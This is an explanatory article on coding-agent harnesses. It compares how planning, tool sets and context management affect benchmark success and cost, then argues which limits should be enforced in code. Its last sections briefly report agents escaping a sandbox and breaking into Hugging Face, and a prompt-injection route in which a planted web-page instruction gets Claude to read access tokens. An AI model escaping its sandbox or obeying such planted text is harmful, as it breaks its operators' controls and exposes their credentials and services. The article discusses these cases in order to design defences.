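The plan is a to-do list. The harness prompts the model to write one before it does anything else, then shows it the current version at every turn. The model chooses the items and decides when to tick them off, and no code checks that a ticked item is done. The table shows the success rate and the average cost per task.

| Model | SWE-bench, no plan | SWE-bench, plan | Terminal-Bench, no plan | Terminal-Bench, plan |
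|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6%, $0.02 | 25.2%, $0.09 | 9.0%, $0.08 | 13.5%, $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6%, $0.25 | 44.0%, $0.34 | 28.1%, $0.38 | 28.1%, $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8%, $3.31 | 65.8%, $2.33 | 46.1%, $2.52 | 44.9%, $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 39.3%, $3.71 | 37.1%, $2.22 |

The plan nearly doubled the smallest model's success on SWE-bench, the only statistically significant change in success in the table. Without a plan, this model stopped early. Its median run lasted five turns, and 69% of its runs ended before it had edited anything, mostly while it was still looking for the right code. With a plan, only 28% ended without an edit, and the median run lasted 40 turns, which also raised the cost.

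The 550B and Mistral models made an edit in about 98% of SWE-bench runs with or without a plan, but they tended to keep working too long afterwards. The plan cut the 550B model's median run from 108 turns to 74 and Mistral's from 68 to 53, mainly because the models ran fewer tests and other checks after the edit. Their costs fell by about 30%.

In this harness, the model is told only to write a short summary when the task is done, so it largely decides for itself when to stop. A to-do list could plausibly influence that decision by encouraging a weak model to continue while items are open and a strong model to stop once they are all ticked.

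Fan and colleagues call the skipped checks redundant, which may be slightly too strong. In six comparisons using the three larger models, the plan lowered the success rate five times and never raised it, though none of these differences is significant. The 550B model fixed ten more of the 500 issues without a plan, at about $49 per extra fix. If this difference is real, the extra cost could be worthwhile for an important bug.

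The 120B model's results don't fall neatly between those of the other models. With a plan, the share of its SWE-bench runs that ended without an edit rose from 16% to 24%, while the smallest model's share fell.

### Ready-made tools or a bare shell

The full set of tools includes a shell and separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files. In the shell-only setting, the agent has to do these file operations with shell commands.

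| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 10.2%, $0.03 | 13.5%, $0.14 | 3.4%, $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 42.4%, $0.35 | 28.1%, $0.28 | 23.6%, $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 69.4%, $1.11 | 44.9%, $2.43 | 50.6%, $1.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 45.4%, $1.72 | 37.1%, $2.22 | 43.8%, $2.75 |

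The smallest model kept calling tools that the harness no longer offered, presumably because it had learned to call them in training. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call.

The 550B model did better with only a shell, and on SWE-bench it cost about half as much. Its largest edit in a typical SWE-bench run grew from 18 lines to 54, and the number of times it returned to change a file it had already edited fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per task.

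Mistral's results show that a model's general ability doesn't determine whether it benefits from tools beyond a shell. With all the tools, Mistral solved slightly more SWE-bench issues than the 550B model, but with only a shell its score fell by 23 points, and a third of its runs ended without an edit. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the shell, its score rose by about seven points with only a shell, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

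Fan and colleagues found that with a bare shell, the 550B model saved more on SWE-bench than on Terminal-Bench, and Mistral's cost on Terminal-Bench rose by 24%. These results don't support their claim that the savings are greatest on command-line tasks.

The file tools also contain the read-before-write check, and they test Python code for errors after each edit. Removing these tools improved the 550B model's results but also removed a safeguard. A designer who wants both the better results and the safeguard would have to enforce the safeguard elsewhere, for example by making important files read-only in the sandbox.

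### Fitting a long run into the window

If the harness doesn't manage the record, a run fails when the record outgrows the context window. The harness can prevent this by replacing old tool results with short notes, by having the model summarise the oldest part of the record, or by replacing tool results first and summarising only if the record is still too long. The table shows the average gain on SWE-bench, in percentage points, across the four such methods that Fan and colleagues tried.

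| Model | 32,000-token window | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 12.2 | 4.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 30.4 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 48.4 | 35.0 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 51.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 35.7 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

Most of the gain comes from runs that would otherwise have been cut off. Without management, 79% of runs overflowed with the smallest window, most of them while the agent was still looking for the relevant code, and 9% overflowed with the largest window. No managed run overflowed at any window size.

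Unlike the plan, this part of the harness helped the stronger models most, because it let them continue and solve tasks they would otherwise have left unfinished. The 550B model, which had the longest runs, gained six points even with the largest window. This part therefore remains useful with a better model, though a larger window might make it unnecessary until people give the agent longer tasks.

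Using notes first and summaries only when necessary was the cheapest method overall, with about the same success as the others. Storing the removed tool results and giving the agent a tool to fetch them was of almost no use to any model. In 36 of the 64 settings with this tool, the agent never used it. Average success was 0.4 points lower than when the harness discarded the results.

### Evidence from stronger models

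The study's best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 50.6%. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) listed scores of 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark. The study's "stronger" models are therefore well behind the best ones. The study also ran each setting only once per task and tried only one kind of plan.

Some data on newer models also suggest that stronger models depend less on their makers' harnesses. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) analyses results from the software company Ramp, which ran 13 models in their makers' harnesses and in a generic one with only a shell. In the generic harness, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 67.8% to 71.2% and Claude Fable 5.2's barely changed, while GPT-6 Luna's fell from 52.4% to 42.6%. But GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder only 0.8, although the two have almost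 the same score on a general index of ability. That index explains about 30% of the variation in these changes, and with 13 models the trend is only borderline significant (p = 0.051).

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared model makers' own harnesses with a neutral one on 80 coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. The sample is too small to rule out differences of several points, but the result suggests that tuning a harness to a model adds little to the model's success rate. It doesn't show that the models could work without a harness, because the neutral harness was also a complete one.

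Harnesses may differ more in token use than in success rate. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses and found that pass rates differed by up to eight points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. But McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, cites a benchmark with a larger gap in success, on which the same model scored from 52.4 to 76.2 depending on the harness.

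Adding parts to a harness can also make agents perform worse. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, leading agents failed tasks they had previously solved after their harnesses gained more tools, skills or helper agents, though the models hadn't changed.

### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic has described removing parts from its harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be nearing the end of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers had the harness periodically clear the context and start a fresh agent with written notes from the last one. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this in the same harness, and the resets had become "dead weight".

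An Anthropic engineer described a harness that used three agents to build whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a builder wrote the program one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application to look for faults. The engineer first tried to simplify the harness radically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time.

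When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work into single features, and the builder then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program. The engineer kept the planner because, without it, the builder started without a specification and produced applications with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but ran it only after the builder had finished a full pass. It still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

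The engineer concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks the model can't do reliably on its own, and that there are fewer such tasks with Opus 4.6. This is plausible, but it rests on one person's judgement of a few long runs. Building the music program alone took about four hours and $124, and the post reports no run in which the same model handled the same request with the work divided into features as before.

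### Which limits should stay in code

McAteer argues that models keep taking over functions of the harness, and that engineers keep deleting the parts that are no longer needed. In *Agent harness engineering*, an article published by the software company Red Hat, Shaket (2026) argues that capabilities move into the model, but permissions, sandboxing and policy have to be enforced as infrastructure. The article opens with the agents that escaped their sandbox in July and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Red Hat sells this kind of infrastructure, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

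The distinction is still justified. A better model may work out how to issue a $900 refund, but it can't determine through ability alone whether the shop wants to allow one, because that is the owner's decision. A more capable agent can also do more with any access it has. *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (Ableidinger, 2026) points out that an agent on a laptop typically inherits its user's access to the network, the files and the credentials in memory.

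A better model can replace some control flow, as Opus 4.6 did with the division into features that Anthropic removed. Modular, another infrastructure company, says that a better model doesn't replace control flow, permissions or verification, but for control flow this is only partly true.

The best objection to keeping limits fixed is that they also contain guesses about what models can't do, as Anthropic's engineer says of every part of a harness. A cap of 50 steps, or a rule that a person must approve each edit, may have suited a model that often went wrong but may only slow down its successor. McAteer notes that Claude Code replaced approval of every change with permission rules. These were looser, but code still enforced them.

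Whether a limit has become a needless cost depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose a person's approval costs the shop $3 and a wrong refund costs it $400. If the reviewer catches every mistake, approval pays for itself only when the model gets more than

3 / 400 = 0.75%

of these refunds wrong. About 400 refunds in a row without a mistake would be reasonable evidence that a new model is below that rate, and the shop could then stop reviewing them. If the action is deleting a database worth $1 million, the threshold is three in a million, and it would take about a million deletions without a mistake to show that the model is below it. Nobody will have that evidence, and each new model would have to start again. The objection is therefore strong for small, frequent risks and weak for rare disasters. Fan and colleagues can't settle how much permission checks cost a stronger model,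 because they never varied them.

Limits can also become too weak as models improve. Anthropic's hosted agents used to run the code Claude wrote in the same container as the company's access tokens, so an attacker could steal the tokens by planting an instruction in a web page that got Claude to read them. Restricting each token's permissions would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic's engineers considered this another guess about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, so they moved the tokens out of the container. When the agent calls an outside service, a separate program now fetches the token and makes the call. The agent never holds the token, but it can still misuse any call the program accepts, so someone has to decide which calls to allow.
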